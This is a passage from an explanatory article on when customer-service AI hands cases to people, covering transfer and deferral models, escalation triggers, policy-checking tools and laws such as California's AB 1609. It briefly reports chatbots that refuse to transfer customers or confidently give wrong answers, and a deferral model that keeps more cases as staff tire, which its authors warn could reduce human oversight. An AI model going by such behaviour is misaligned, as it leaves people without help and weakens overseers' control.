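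Replacing a human gatekeeper with an algorithm removes the human's incentives, but it also loses what a person picks up from a customer that never gets into the data. *Algorithmic Gatekeeping*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, calls this "soft information". When there is little of it, the algorithm is better if the distortion in the human's referrals exceeds the standard deviation of the soft information. A receptionist who protects themselves by referring too many patients may still be worth keeping if they can hear that a regular caller sounds unusually frightened. Having an algorithm screen cases first helps when human gatekeepers refer too few cases, but not when they refer too many.

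Sometimes having no gatekeeper is best. *Staffing and routing in a two-tier call centre* (Hasija, Pinker and Shumsky, 2005) compares a two-level service with one where customers go straight to experts. When waiting is costly, direct access is better unless the gatekeepers are highly skilled.

### Continue, transfer warm or transfer cold

In Dada and colleagues' model, a human agent works through a list of possible fixes, each with a known duration and chance of success. When a fix fails, the agent chooses between continuing, a warm transfer and a cold transfer, knowing whether an expert is free and whether another customer is arriving.

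A warm transfer saves the expert time, but the agent has to wait with the customer until an expert is free and can't serve anyone else in the meantime. A cold transfer frees the agent immediately but takes more of the expert's time. A cold transfer is therefore better for the firm when:

profit per period × extra periods the agent loses > extra cost of the expert

Suppose a cold transfer adds 10 to the expert's cost, the handover itself takes three periods, and in any period there is a 50% chance that an expert is free and a 50% chance that a new customer arrives. Under the model's formula, a warm transfer then takes two extra periods of the agent's time if an expert is free and nobody is arriving, and six if no expert is free and somebody is arriving. The more a firm earns per period of an agent's time, the less often it should transfer warm. A firm that earns 1 per period should always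 do so, one that earns 3 should do so only when an expert is free and nobody is arriving, and one that earns 6 should never do so.

*Operational Strategies for Customer Service*, an earlier version of the paper, gives the figures behind customers' preference for warm transfers. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan surveyed 202 people in the United States in July 2023 and asked them to imagine that a live agent couldn't fix their Wi-Fi or phone plan and had to transfer them. About 72% chose a warm transfer. Average satisfaction was 3.80 out of 5 for warm transfers and 2.53 for cold ones. Those averages are based only partly on experience, since 31% of respondents had never had a warm transfer and rated one they imagined. The survey also didn't ask about chatbots, so it can't show how people feel when software hands them over.

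The best policy in this model can be complicated because it may differ after every failed attempt, but simple rules do almost as well. Dada and colleagues tested policies under which the agent makes a set number of attempts and then transfers the customer. The number depends on how busy the agent and the experts are. They generated 1.2 million random examples for each length of list, from three possible fixes to six. Such a policy was optimal in over 95% of them, and on average it fell short of the best profit by no more than 0.006%. In a smaller version with room for six waiting customers, transferring after a failed attempt once three were waiting was also close to the best policy. This supports the kind of limit a surgery could put on its AI receptionist, though the model includes no emergencies.

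A chatbot's time costs the firm almost nothing, so in the model the chatbot tries everything its developers have programmed before it transfers anyone. The customer's time has value, but it affects the firm only by influencing whether customers choose the chatbot, choose a live agent or go elsewhere.

The model also assumes that a chatbot can only make cold transfers. That reflects the technology Dada and colleagues were describing, but newer software can pass on a summary of the conversation. By the model's logic, a chatbot that can do this always should, because the drawback of a warm transfer is that it takes up a human agent's time, and a chatbot's time isn't scarce.

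In one of the paper's numerical examples, a firm without a chatbot does best with three agents who transfer every customer after one failed attempt, and it earns a profit of 1.70 per period. Adding a chatbot that resolves about 30% of requests raises this to 2.40. If the three agents also stop transferring customers and finish every request themselves, profit rises to 2.70, and with two agents it reaches 2.82. In this example, the chatbot makes it worthwhile to give better service to the customers who reach a person. With different costs, the firm may do best with no human agents, if chatbots are good and cheap, or with no chatbot, if chatbots are expensive and wages are low. Every version of the model assumes that the firm eventually solves the problem of each customer it admits, so it leaves out customers who give up on the chatbot halfway through.

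Oshrat, Aumann and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Customer Service Combining Human Operators and Virtual Agents*, take more care with the customer's time. Their chatbot gets one attempt at each question. The customer joins the queue for a human operator on arrival and moves up it while talking to the chatbot, so they keep their place if the chatbot fails. In an experiment with 20 participants, each playing one customer among several simulated ones, the wait for a person was about the same when an operator served 18 customers with the chatbot's help as when an operator served 11 alone. With the chatbot, answers arrived sooner and satisfaction was higher.

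They also prove that such a system can serve more clients with shorter waits, as long as the number of clients doesn't grow too much. The proof assumes that the chatbot quickly recognises questions it cannot answer, which isn't true of a chatbot that confidently gives wrong answers.

### Learning the policy while the queue runs

The models above require knowing in advance how often each attempt will work. A firm with a new chatbot doesn't know this and has to use the chatbot with real customers to find out. Montanari and colleagues study how to learn these success rates while controlling the queue.

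In one model, a task of a random type arrives in each period, and each type has its own queue for the human agent. The more the firm spends on the chatbot's attempt, the more likely the attempt is to succeed. At first, the firm doesn't know how good the chatbot is at each type of task or how quickly the human agent can finish it.

Their policy uses optimistic estimates of both. A type with little data gets the benefit of the doubt, so the system tries it and learns more. It then uses the chatbot on a task only when:

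weight of this type × estimated chance of success × number waiting ≥ V

The weight is the penalty for leaving a task of that type unfinished, and V sets how much chatbot costs count relative to the queue. When the human queue is below the limit, it is too short to justify the cost of the chatbot, so the task goes straight to the person without a chatbot attempt. The person works on the queue with the highest product of weight, length and estimated speed.

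Montanari and colleagues prove a limit on this policy's regret, which is its extra cost compared with the best policy of someone who knew all the numbers from the start. Over T tasks of K types, regret grows no faster than K√(T log T). Four times as many tasks bring only a little over twice as much regret, so the extra cost per task shrinks towards zero. They also prove that the human queues are stable, meaning that the backlog grows more slowly than the number of tasks.

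A stable queue in this sense can still be long. The proof sets V to the square root of T, which is 100 for 10,000 tasks. For a type with a weight of 1 and a 50% chance of success, the chatbot would start to help only once 200 tasks of that type were waiting. A backlog of that size might be acceptable at an IT helpdesk but not at a doctor's surgery.

The proof also requires some spare human capacity when the chatbot is doing all it can. In the paper's main simulation, the work would keep about two and a half people busy without the chatbot, but one person would be busy only 68% of the time if the chatbot tried every task. In that simulation, the policy did better than three simpler ones, including always using the chatbot and never using it. The simulations use invented data, and the system in them always learns whether the chatbot succeeded. A system that counted customers who gave up as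 successes would overrate the chatbot on the tasks where people give up most.

### What if the assumptions are wrong?

Every threshold so far depends on knowing the costs, so an error in the costs makes the threshold wrong too. The 1% threshold should be 2% if a missed emergency costs 500 instead of 1,000, and 0.5% if it costs 2,000. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that people usually don't know these costs, and proposes a method that doesn't require them and instead limits how often the system may hand over.

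A surgery could do something similar by deciding that staff can take 200 of every 1,000 calls and passing on the 200 with the highest risk. This limit implies a judgement about how much worse a missed emergency is than an unneeded handoff, even if the surgery never states one. If the 200th riskiest call has a 0.5% risk, the surgery is acting as if a miss were 199 times as bad. That ratio is worth calculating and checking with a doctor.

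Chow's rule also needs accurate probabilities, especially near the threshold. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains, a system with a threshold of 0.8 makes the same choice whether its chance of being right is 0.88 or 0.96. But an error that puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold leads to the wrong choice. GPT-5-mini was overconfident by 27 points on toxic comments. If the refund chatbot were equally overconfident, an answer it was 90% sure of would be right only 63% of the time, and acting on it would cost 18.50 on average, compared with 5 for asking.

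Calibration is particularly hard to check for rare dangers. Suppose clinicians follow up 1,000 calls that the system rated at 1% risk and find 10 emergencies. The observed rate matches the prediction, but the true risk could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. The surgery will also have few outcomes for calls below the threshold, because of the selective labels problem.

The assumption most likely to cause harm is that whoever sets the threshold pays for the mistakes. Suppose a wrong refusal costs a customer 50, but the company loses only 6 on average because few customers complain. If a worker's time still costs 5, the company's best threshold is 1 − 5/6, or about 17%. The chatbot could be wrong four times out of five and the company would still save money by letting it act. The company's calculation would be correct, and better calibration wouldn't change the threshold.

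Health economists have studied a version of this problem. *Health Service Gatekeepers* (Malcomson, 2004) considers gatekeepers who pay for treatment out of a fixed fee, as an insurer that controls access to care does. When treatment already looks worth its cost, these gatekeepers have too strong an incentive to keep investigating that cost, presumably because they gain if they find a reason to refuse.

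A company that loses nothing when customers wait in a queue has little reason to count their time, so it may also hand over too many cases to too few staff. Handing over too few cases or too many can then cost the company little but harm callers, some through refusals they never appeal and others through hours on hold.

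## How are handoff rules written, and what does the law require?

A company can write its escalation policy as instructions in ordinary language, such as "transfer anyone who asks for a person", without calculating any thresholds. Each instruction has a trigger, and each kind of trigger misses different people.

By default, Fin, Intercom's customer service agent, hands a conversation to a person when the customer clearly asks for one, shows strong frustration or anger, or gets stuck repeating themselves. Declan Ivory, who runs the company's customer support, describes these triggers in Fin's *Drawing the AI-to-human line, and deciding who's accountable for it*. Companies can add rules based on data, such as order value, and plain-language guidance for things no data field records, such as repeated visits to the cancellation page. Ivory gives no figures for how well any of this works, so Fin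 serves here only as an example of how companies write their rules.

### Five kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is a request for a person. It fails when the customer doesn't ask, or asks in words the software doesn't recognise, as might happen with "Can somebody please sort this out?" A company may also be able to turn the trigger off. Fin's rules and guidance override its defaults, and Ivory notes that they can prevent an escalation as well as cause one. Even a recognised request achieves little if no staff are working. Ivory advises companies to enter their staff's hours, because otherwise Fin might refuse to transfer a customer without offering another way to get help.

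A listed topic or warning sign can trigger an escalation even if the customer hasn't asked for a person. Ivory suggests writing guidance for medical, legal and financial advice, for billing, and for vulnerable customers. Such lists easily become too broad. Ivory warns against escalating whenever a customer wants to discuss billing, since the AI can handle many billing questions. He writes that broad guidance sharply increases escalations, partly because most customers accept a handoff when the AI offers one, even if the AI could have solved the problem. During a period of frequent changes, Fin's own support team sent all pricing and billing questions to people, then returned them to the AI after improving its source material.

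In medicine, a list of trigger phrases can also be too narrow. Someone having a heart attack may ring about indigestion, and a list that includes "chest pain" won't trigger a handoff. It might trigger one for a caller who mentions a heart attack their father had ten years ago.

Anger and repetition are signs that the system is failing someone, but they are poor guides to how badly that person needs help. A rule based on anger would hand over a customer who swears about a late parcel but miss a frightened patient who politely answers every question. Repetition is probably the better sign, although the system has to recognise the same request in different words. Whoever writes the rule also has to choose how many repeats to allow. Ivory gives the example of a customer who asks the same question twice. A limit of three would catch fewer people, because some will have hung up by then.

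Low confidence works as a handoff trigger only if the system is well calibrated. In conversation, the system may also misunderstand a request and still have high confidence in its answer. For example, software that mishears a caller as requesting a repeat prescription can have 99% confidence in how to handle that request.

A limit on the system's authority is the easiest trigger to enforce, because it needn't depend on the model's judgement. If a company lets its chatbot refund up to £100, the payment software can block anything larger until a person approves it. The chatbot could still exceed the limit with two £60 refunds, unless the software adds them up. A more serious weakness is that these limits rarely cover refusals. A chatbot with no power to issue refunds can still wrongly tell a customer that they don't qualify for one.

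A company can use several triggers and have the AI hand over to a person if any one of them goes off. If two triggers each catch 70% of the cases that need a person, and their errors are unrelated, together they catch 91%. If each also goes off in 5% of the cases that don't need a person, together they hand over nearly 10% of those cases. In practice the misses probably overlap, since a shy customer may neither ask for a person nor show anger, so the two triggers would catch fewer than 91%.

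### What the model's developer fixes

A company that builds a customer service assistant usually starts with a model that another company trained, and that developer has already set some of the handoff rules. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how its Claude models should behave. Under it, businesses that build on Claude ("operators") can restrict what Claude does, so a bank can limit it to banking. But whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. It should also point users to emergency services or give basic safety information if someone's life is at risk.

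OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, gives similar guidance. A model need not explain why it declines a request, but it should make clear that it is declining. If a user may harm themselves, the model should encourage them to seek support and give them details of crisis services where appropriate.

These defaults help when a company has written no rule for emergencies or has no staff at night. But telling someone to call an ambulance is not a handoff, because nobody has accepted the case and nobody will notice if the person doesn't call. A model can transfer a user only if the operator has connected it to someone. The defaults also depend on the model recognising that it can't help or that a life is at risk. Both documents describe how the models should behave, but training doesn't guarantee that they will.

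### Checking whether the system followed the rule

Once a company has written a rule, it needs to know whether its system follows it. Fin's reports show which rule or guidance caused each escalation, and Ivory suggests that staff also flag whether a handoff needed a person. Together, these should reveal rules that are too broad, but not missed escalations, because staff never see those conversations.

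Finding missed handoffs requires a test that works on any conversation, including those the AI closed. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) turns written policies into small programs that do this. One of its policies requires a customer service agent to hand over once the customer has raised the same unresolved problem three times. Rephrasing the problem counts, and so does complaining that the agent hasn't fixed it. A message doesn't count if it moves the request forward, for instance by asking a new question or giving information that changes the situation.

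One version of their program breaks the policy into two questions:

- Was escalation warranted? A model reads the whole conversation and decides whether the customer raised the same problem three times.
- Did the reply escalate? A model reads only the agent's last reply. Transferring the customer counts, as does opening a ticket for a human specialist, but giving out a phone number does not.

The agent acted correctly if the two answers match. Asking the questions separately lets a company see whether a mismatch is a missed escalation or an unneeded one and, if the checking program makes a mistake, which question it got wrong. But because this version looks for an escalation only in the last reply, it passes an agent that makes a customer repeat themselves ten times before transferring them.

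To build such a program, a strong model starts with the whole policy as a single question, reviews the conversations the program gets wrong, and rewrites the program. Other models generate new conversations designed to expose the program's mistakes. Smaller, cheaper models then answer the questions in the finished program.

Mazza and Levi tested the finished programs on 286 conversations, of which about a quarter were missed escalations and another quarter were unneeded ones. GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, judged 56% correctly when given the whole policy at once, little better than guessing. With SCOPE's programs, it reached 82%. A rival method, AFlow, which could let the model reason in intermediate steps, did slightly better at 86%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached 91% using the programs written for GPT-5.4-nano, compared with 89% for the much more expensive GPT-5.5 using the whole policy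 and extended reasoning.

A company's real conversations would contain far fewer mistakes than this test set. Suppose the agent mishandles 50 conversations in 1,000 and the checker is right 89% of the time on good and bad conversations alike. It would flag about 45 of the mishandled conversations and about 105 that the agent handled correctly, so more than two-thirds of its alarms would be false. The checker would still be useful, because a person would have to read only about 150 conversations instead of 1,000 to find most of the mistakes.

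One of the invented conversations shows how hard it is to write the policy. A customer asks for a refund on a blender that hasn't arrived, and the agent suggests checking the tracking link. The customer finds that somebody signed for the parcel three days ago and asks again for a refund. The agent suggests asking the neighbours. The customer has already asked everyone, and requests the refund a third time.

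An early version of the program counted three requests and wrongly flagged the agent for not escalating. Under the policy, the second message didn't count as a repeat because it contained new information, which turned a lost parcel into a disputed delivery. So the agent was right to keep the case, log a report and ask the customer to wait three to five business days.

Many people would think the customer needed a person by then. Doing what the agent asked kept the customer's count below three, while someone who ignored the suggestion and demanded a refund three times would have qualified for a handoff. A program like SCOPE can show that a system followed its rule, but somebody still has to decide whether the rule is good.

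### California's 15-minute rule

Until recently, companies could mostly decide for themselves whether customers reached a person. In California, that changes for large businesses on 1 January 2027, when AB 1609 takes effect, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 28 September 2026, as *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026) reports.

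The enacted text, which appears in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), applies to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally. During business hours, they must give customers in California a simple way to ask for a person on every platform where they offer customer service. Ordinary commands, menu choices and spoken requests are enough, so a customer shouldn't need to know a special phrase. The business must then make a good-faith effort to do one of two things:

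- connect the customer to a person within 15 minutes of the request
- give the customer a specific time, within one business day, when a person will contact them.

Once a person has answered, the business must also try not to keep the customer waiting for more than 15 minutes at a time, or more than an hour in total. It may not pass a chatbot off as a human, and it must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable customer would probably be misled.

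The law is much looser than "15 minutes" suggests, because the business can choose to offer an appointment instead. A customer who asks for a person on Friday afternoon could lawfully get a call on Monday afternoon. Under the April version of the bill, the customer would have made that choice and received an estimate of the wait.

The legislature also softened the bill in other ways. When Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur introduced it in January, it required a live representative within five minutes (Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, 2026). By mid-April the limit was 15 minutes, and businesses only had to make a good-faith effort to meet it. Under the enacted law, a business meets the good-faith requirement if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" that it designed to comply with the law.

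The law exempts hospitals' communications about care, appointments and billing. It also exempts credit reporting agencies, lines that only other businesses or employees use, and telephone and water services that comply with the state regulator's rules. Pharmacies can comply by returning a call within one business hour. The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to emails, web forms or voicemail. The law excuses businesses during emergencies, power cuts, computer outages and other events they couldn't foresee or control.

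Only a public prosecutor can enforce the law. The penalty is up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one. For a business with revenue of $500 million, a single $10,000 penalty is 0.002% of a year's revenue. But if every failed request counted as a separate violation, 1,000 of them could cost nearly $10 million. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies asked lawmakers to rule out counting violations by customer or by call. The enacted text doesn't rule this out, so prosecutors and courts will have to decide how to count them.

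### The arguments over AB 1609

The bill's sponsor was a trade union, District 9 of the Communications Workers of America. *Customer service chatbots* (2026), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes a statement in which the union argues that AI tools leave people in repetitive loops with scripted replies, and that failing to reach help can put their health, jobs and basic needs at risk. The union also wants to protect customer service workers from losing their jobs. But if chatbots become good enough that few customers ask for a person, the law won't protect many jobs, even though it will still protect the customers who do ask.

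Surveys support the claim that customers want to talk to people. The committee cites one by Ipsos, which it dates to 2024, in which 88% of respondents preferred to talk to a human and 85% said they usually needed one to solve their problem. Chatbots have improved a lot since then, so the second figure may now be too high. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), which begins by saying that "everybody hates" these chatbots, quotes a survey of 594 consumers. The survey was done by a company whose head wrote about it in *Forbes*. It found that 81% would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately, but only 28% of that group would wait more than five minutes. The change from five minutes to 15 matters because many customers would give up during a wait that the law allows.

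The main opposition came from a coalition of business groups that included bankers, insurers and technology companies. In a letter of 15 June, the Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2026) objected that fixed time limits make it harder to put urgent calls first. An electricity company, for example, should answer someone reporting a dangerous fault before someone asking about a bill. This is a reasonable worry about a strict limit, since a delay matters much more for some callers than for others. But the appointment option largely resolves it, because a company can connect the caller reporting the fault immediately and book the other for the next day.

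CalChamber also argues that businesses might have to staff for peak demand all the time. The simple queue model from the previous section suggests that this is more likely for small teams. A single worker who can clear 10 cases an hour and receives 8 would keep nearly half of customers waiting more than 15 minutes. Ten such workers sharing one queue of 80 cases an hour would be just as busy, but only about 0.3% of customers would wait that long, because a long case holds up one worker while the other nine keep serving customers. Businesses with revenue above $500 million are likely to have large teams, so they should be able to handle an ordinary busy hour. They would still have to rely on appointments when a sudden surge brought in more cases than the whole team could handle.

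The coalition also complained that the bill didn't specify whether any live representative would do, or only one who could solve the problem. The enacted law defines a customer service agent as a person who provides customer service or support for the business. A company could therefore connect a fraud victim to a general agent within 15 minutes and then transfer them to a specialist. The limits on later waiting make this less attractive, but the law doesn't require anyone to solve the problem.

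The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), a comment that the free-market think tank submitted in March, criticises the five-minute version. It points out that demand for customer service rises and falls, and that chatbots exist partly to absorb these changes. It also says the bill would have been hard to enforce. Companies didn't have to record response times, so the attorney general would have had to prove repeated failures from customers' complaints alone. Later changes dealt with much of the first objection but made the enforcement problem worse, because the enacted law still requires no log of response times and drops the earlier requirement that companies set up a complaint process.

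Reason Foundation would prefer a standard based on whether customers get their problems resolved, whether by a person or a machine. That is closer to what customers want, and it wouldn't force a company to provide a person where software does the job better. But resolution is hard to measure. Companies would presumably report their own rates, and some count a customer who silently gives up as a success. It is much harder to dispute whether a customer asked for a person and how long it took for somebody to answer.

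### Europe and New York

Several other laws give people a way past an automated system, but they apply at different moments and to different businesses.

| Law | What brings in a person | Time limit | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1609 | The customer asks | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| EU, Directive 2023/2673 | The consumer asks, mainly before signing a financial contract at a distance | None set | Has applied since 19 June 2026 |
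| EU, GDPR Article 22 | The person asks after a significant, fully automated decision | One month to respond | In force since 2018 |
| Spain, Law 10/2025 | The customer asks | Three minutes on average, for 95% of requests | Companies have until late December 2026 to adapt |
| New York City, proposed rules | The customer asks, or the chatbot can't help | "Reasonable and timely" | Proposed in October 2026 |

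The EU directive covers financial services bought at a distance, such as loans and insurance. If a seller uses online tools such as a chatbot, a consumer can request and obtain human intervention before signing the contract, and afterwards "in justified cases". The staff member must use the same language as the seller's pre-contract information. Someone who read a policy in Polish and reaches a helpline in English is therefore entitled to help in Polish, but sellers don't have to add languages. The directive doesn't require sellers to respond within a fixed number of minutes.

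Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. An automatic refusal of a loan could fall under Article 22. A chatbot that keeps giving useless answers about a late parcel probably would not, because it hasn't decided anything that significant. Someone who gives up before applying for a loan also has no decision to contest.

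Spain's customer service law is the strictest of these on speed. It applies to large companies and to providers of basic services such as energy, water, transport and telecommunications, and they can't make an automated system the only way to get help. Its target differs in form from California's, because companies must answer 95% of requests quickly and can therefore let some routine callers wait while they deal with an emergency. This partly addresses CalChamber's objection without replacing a live answer with an appointment.

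New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed its rules on 20 October 2026. Businesses would have to disclose that they use an automated system and let customers choose a person instead, according to *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026). The system would also have to avoid repeatedly sending people to menus that don't answer their question, or giving them irrelevant or incorrect replies. *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot 'doom loops' in New York* (Gold, 2026) adds that businesses would have to connect a customer to a person quickly if the chatbot can't fulfil the request. The rules were still a proposal in early November, when the law firm ZwillGen described them in *Alexei Klestoff on Proposed NYC Customer Service Chatbot Law* (Davy, 2026).

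The proposal goes further than California's law on records. As Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* explains, businesses would have to count conversations with customers who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. That would reveal some of the failures that a deflection rate doesn't show. The logs would also show whether a customer reached a person or only joined a queue, but not whether that person then corrected the bill or returned the call. A business that offered none of the routes to human help in the rules would be presumed to be deceiving customers unless it proved otherwise.

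### Asking for a person and needing one

Most of these rights begin when the customer asks for a person. This makes them fairly easy to enforce, because a regulator needs to know only when the customer asked and when somebody answered. But a company that complies perfectly with AB 1609 may still miss customers who need a person and don't ask for one, such as a caller who doesn't realise that their symptoms are serious.

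Other rules apply when the system fails, whether or not the customer asks for a person. California's food delivery law, signed in 2025, lets platforms automate customer service, but they must let customers connect promptly with a person if the automation can't address the issue, according to Restaurant Dive. New York's proposed ban on repeated irrelevant replies works similarly. Crisis protocols for companion chatbots also respond to signs of danger even if the user doesn't ask for help, whereas complaint rules for online platforms bring in a person only after somebody objects.

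CalChamber wanted a similar condition in AB 1609, but the legislature left it out. The amendment would have required companies to provide a person only "if a customer service chatbot is unable to address the customer's concerns". A food delivery customer can benefit from the condition without asking for a person, but CalChamber's version might have made customers who had already asked keep trying the chatbot first. The company would also have had a say in when the chatbot had failed, and each further attempt would have saved it a worker's time.

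Rules based on need are harder to enforce because somebody has to judge whether the customer needed a person. A regulator could apply a written test, such as Mazza and Levi's, to a random sample of the conversations that a company's AI closed. This would find customers who raised the same problem three times without reaching a person, but it would miss those who gave up after two attempts unless the regulator also checked which customers came back.

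## Can a model learn when to hand over?

Whoever writes an escalation rule has to think of every trigger in advance. A company can instead collect past cases, mark which ones needed a person, and train a model to recognize such cases. The model may pick up signs that nobody thought to list, but it will also copy any mistakes in the marking.

### Spotting the message where a chatbot fails

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2020) treated handoff as a labelling task in *Time to Transfer*. They collected 7,500 conversations between customers and a sales chatbot on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, and had experts mark each message as "normal" or "transferable". A message counted as transferable if the customer asked for a person, received an unsatisfactory answer or expressed negative emotion, and a repeated message could count too. About 19% of messages were transferable, but 93% of conversations contained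 at least one. Real traffic probably includes far more conversations that a chatbot can finish alone, so a model trained on this data might hand over too often.

The model is a small neural network by today's standards. It reads the words of each message and gives extra weight to rare ones, which often signal a difficult question. It adds a score for emotion, compares the message with all earlier ones to detect repetition, and then estimates the chance that the conversation needs a person at that point. On conversations about clothing, its F1 score was 67.2%, compared with 61.8% for the best competing model. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged messages that do need a handoff, with recall, the share of messages needing a handoff that the model flags. Without the check for repetition, the F1 score fell to 63.7%.

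F1 is a harsh way to score the timing of a handoff. Suppose a conversation needs a person at the sixth message and the model flags the fifth. F1 gives it zero, as it would if the model had flagged the first message, although the customer has lost almost nothing. Liu and colleagues therefore proposed a score that falls gradually with distance:

score = exp(−d² / 2T²)

Here d is the number of messages between the flag and the nearest correct point, and T sets the tolerance. A flag that is one message early scores 0.61 when T is 1, and 0.88 when T is 2. Another setting can favour early handoffs over late ones. At one value, with T at 1, a flag scores 0.72 if it is one message early and 0.37 if one message late. Favouring early handoffs suits a company that would rather use extra staff time than lose a customer who has run out of patience.

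The score averages over only the messages that the model flagged, so it doesn't penalize the model for missing messages it should have flagged. In one of the paper's examples, the experts marked three messages as transferable, and the last was the customer asking "Is any human here?" A model that flagged only that message would get a perfect score, and so could a keyword rule, even though the customer would already have struggled for five messages.

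In *Causal Inference for Chatting Handoff*, Zhong, Qin and colleagues (2022) also accounted for the customer's mood and the cost of staff time. On the clothing data, the penalty for staff time raised F1 only from 67.3% to 67.5%, but unneeded handoffs made up a smaller share of the model's errors. Missed handoffs, the only other kind of error, must therefore have made up a larger share. The penalty may simply have made the model less likely to hand over.

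Large language models have since reduced the need for a separate labelling network, because they can read the whole conversation and choose a handoff as one of several actions. Some systems still don't let the language model make the final decision. In *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026), the model's signals can propose a handoff, but ordinary code decides, using a running count of clarifying questions and requests for a person. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports handoff precision and recall above 90% for a language model that questions customers and routes their cases. Those figures come from different data, so they don't directly measure progress since 2020.

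### Training a model to defer

A model that predicts when a chatbot will fail doesn't consider whether a person would do better. Learning to defer does, and for that it needs three things about each past case: the case itself, the true answer and the answer a person gave. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, describe the standard method, which comes from Mozannar and Sontag's work:

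1. Give the model one output for each possible answer, plus an extra output for "defer".
2. Show it a past case and raise the score of the true answer. If the person also got that case right, raise the score of "defer" as well.
3. Repeat this over all the cases. On a new case, the model picks the output with the highest score.

Suppose a company has 100 similar refund requests, of which it should grant 70 and refuse 30, and a person judged 90 of them correctly. Training raises the score for "grant" 70 times, "refuse" 30 times and "defer" 90 times. The scores settle at 37%, 16% and 47%, in proportion to those counts, so the model defers. If the person had judged only 60 correctly, the scores would be 44%, 19% and 38%, and the model would grant the refund. In effect, the model compares how often the person is right with how often its own best guess would be right.

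This basic method treats the person's time as free. It would hand over every case of a given kind to someone who was only one percentage point better than the model, so a company has to add the cost of asking the person, as the threshold formula does.

Many companies lack the data this method needs. They log what staff decided but have no independent record of whether those decisions were right. If a company treats the staff decision as the true answer, the person is right in all 100 cases by definition. "Defer" then gets 100 increases, which no other output can beat, so the model learns to hand over everything. The true answers must come from another source, such as a second reviewer or the later outcome. The company also needs people's answers on easy cases, which staff may never see once the software is running.

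A company that buys its language model from a developer may be unable to retrain it. For this situation, *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) describes a two-stage version of learning to defer, which keeps the answering model fixed and learns only the deferral rule from data.

### When the people or the cases change

A model trained to defer learns how well particular people performed when the company collected the data, but their performance can change within a morning. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning.

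Mou and colleagues trained a deferral model that also uses how far into a session the person is and whether their recent answers were right. They tested it on image labelling with a simulated person whose accuracy, like a real annotator's, dropped sharply after the 30th of 50 images. The standard model used the same deferral rule throughout, and the person and model together got 90.4% of images right. The new model labelled more images itself once the person's accuracy fell, which raised their combined accuracy to 93.7%. For another annotator, the gain was less than one percentage point. Replaying the annotators' real answers gave similar gains, but each had given only 200 answers, and the smallest gain could be due to chance.

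Most of the improvement came from learning the usual pattern over a session. Accuracy was still 93.3% without any feedback on the person's recent answers. Feedback helped more when the person's accuracy dropped in a way that wasn't in the training data.

In a real service, this method would have the software keep more cases as staff got tired. Mou and colleagues warn that this could reduce human oversight if the software is wrong, and they want people to be able to override it. The software can also measure a person's accuracy only on the cases it passes on, so if it stops deferring to a tired worker, it can't detect that a lunch break has helped.

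A similar problem arises when a system learns how accurate it is. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) considers a language model that sorts its answers by confidence but starts with no record of how often answers at each level are right. It gets this information only when a person reviews an answer. Suppose answers at one level are right 60% of the time, but the first five happen to be correct. A system that took this result at face value would then act on every answer at that level without review, so it would get no evidence to correct its estimate.

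Their algorithm instead assumes the lowest accuracy that the evidence plausibly allows. If the system expects 10,000 rounds, its formula gives an assumed accuracy of only about 10% after five correct answers out of five. Reviews would have to confirm 109 correct answers in a row before the system could act under a 90% threshold. Montanari and colleagues' policy could use optimistic estimates because the firm in their model always learned whether the chatbot had succeeded.

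Saketos and colleagues also adjust the threshold as the queue for experts grows. But they assume that the experts are always right and that accuracy at each confidence level never changes. If a system has stopped sending one kind of answer for review, it wouldn't detect that a change in the company's refund policy had made those answers wrong. Sending staff a small random sample would reveal the errors, though some of those handoffs would be unnecessary.

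*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the technology company T-Tech deals with such changes. The company groups customer service cases by issue and monitors each group separately. If the warning signs for one group pass a limit, the company turns off automation for that group, has operators approve the important actions again, and retrains the model on recent cases. Groups with too few examples stay under human approval until there are more.

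### What language models do by default

A language model hands over at some rate even if nobody has trained it to. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this rate in eight models from four families, using five sets of recorded human decisions. The models predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a comment toxic and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. The fifth set, a side test, covered decisions about whom a driverless car should save in an accident.

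Each test had two turns. In the first, the model received a case and a hint about how predictable such cases were, then made a prediction. For a loan, the hint might be that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. In the second, the model saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person.

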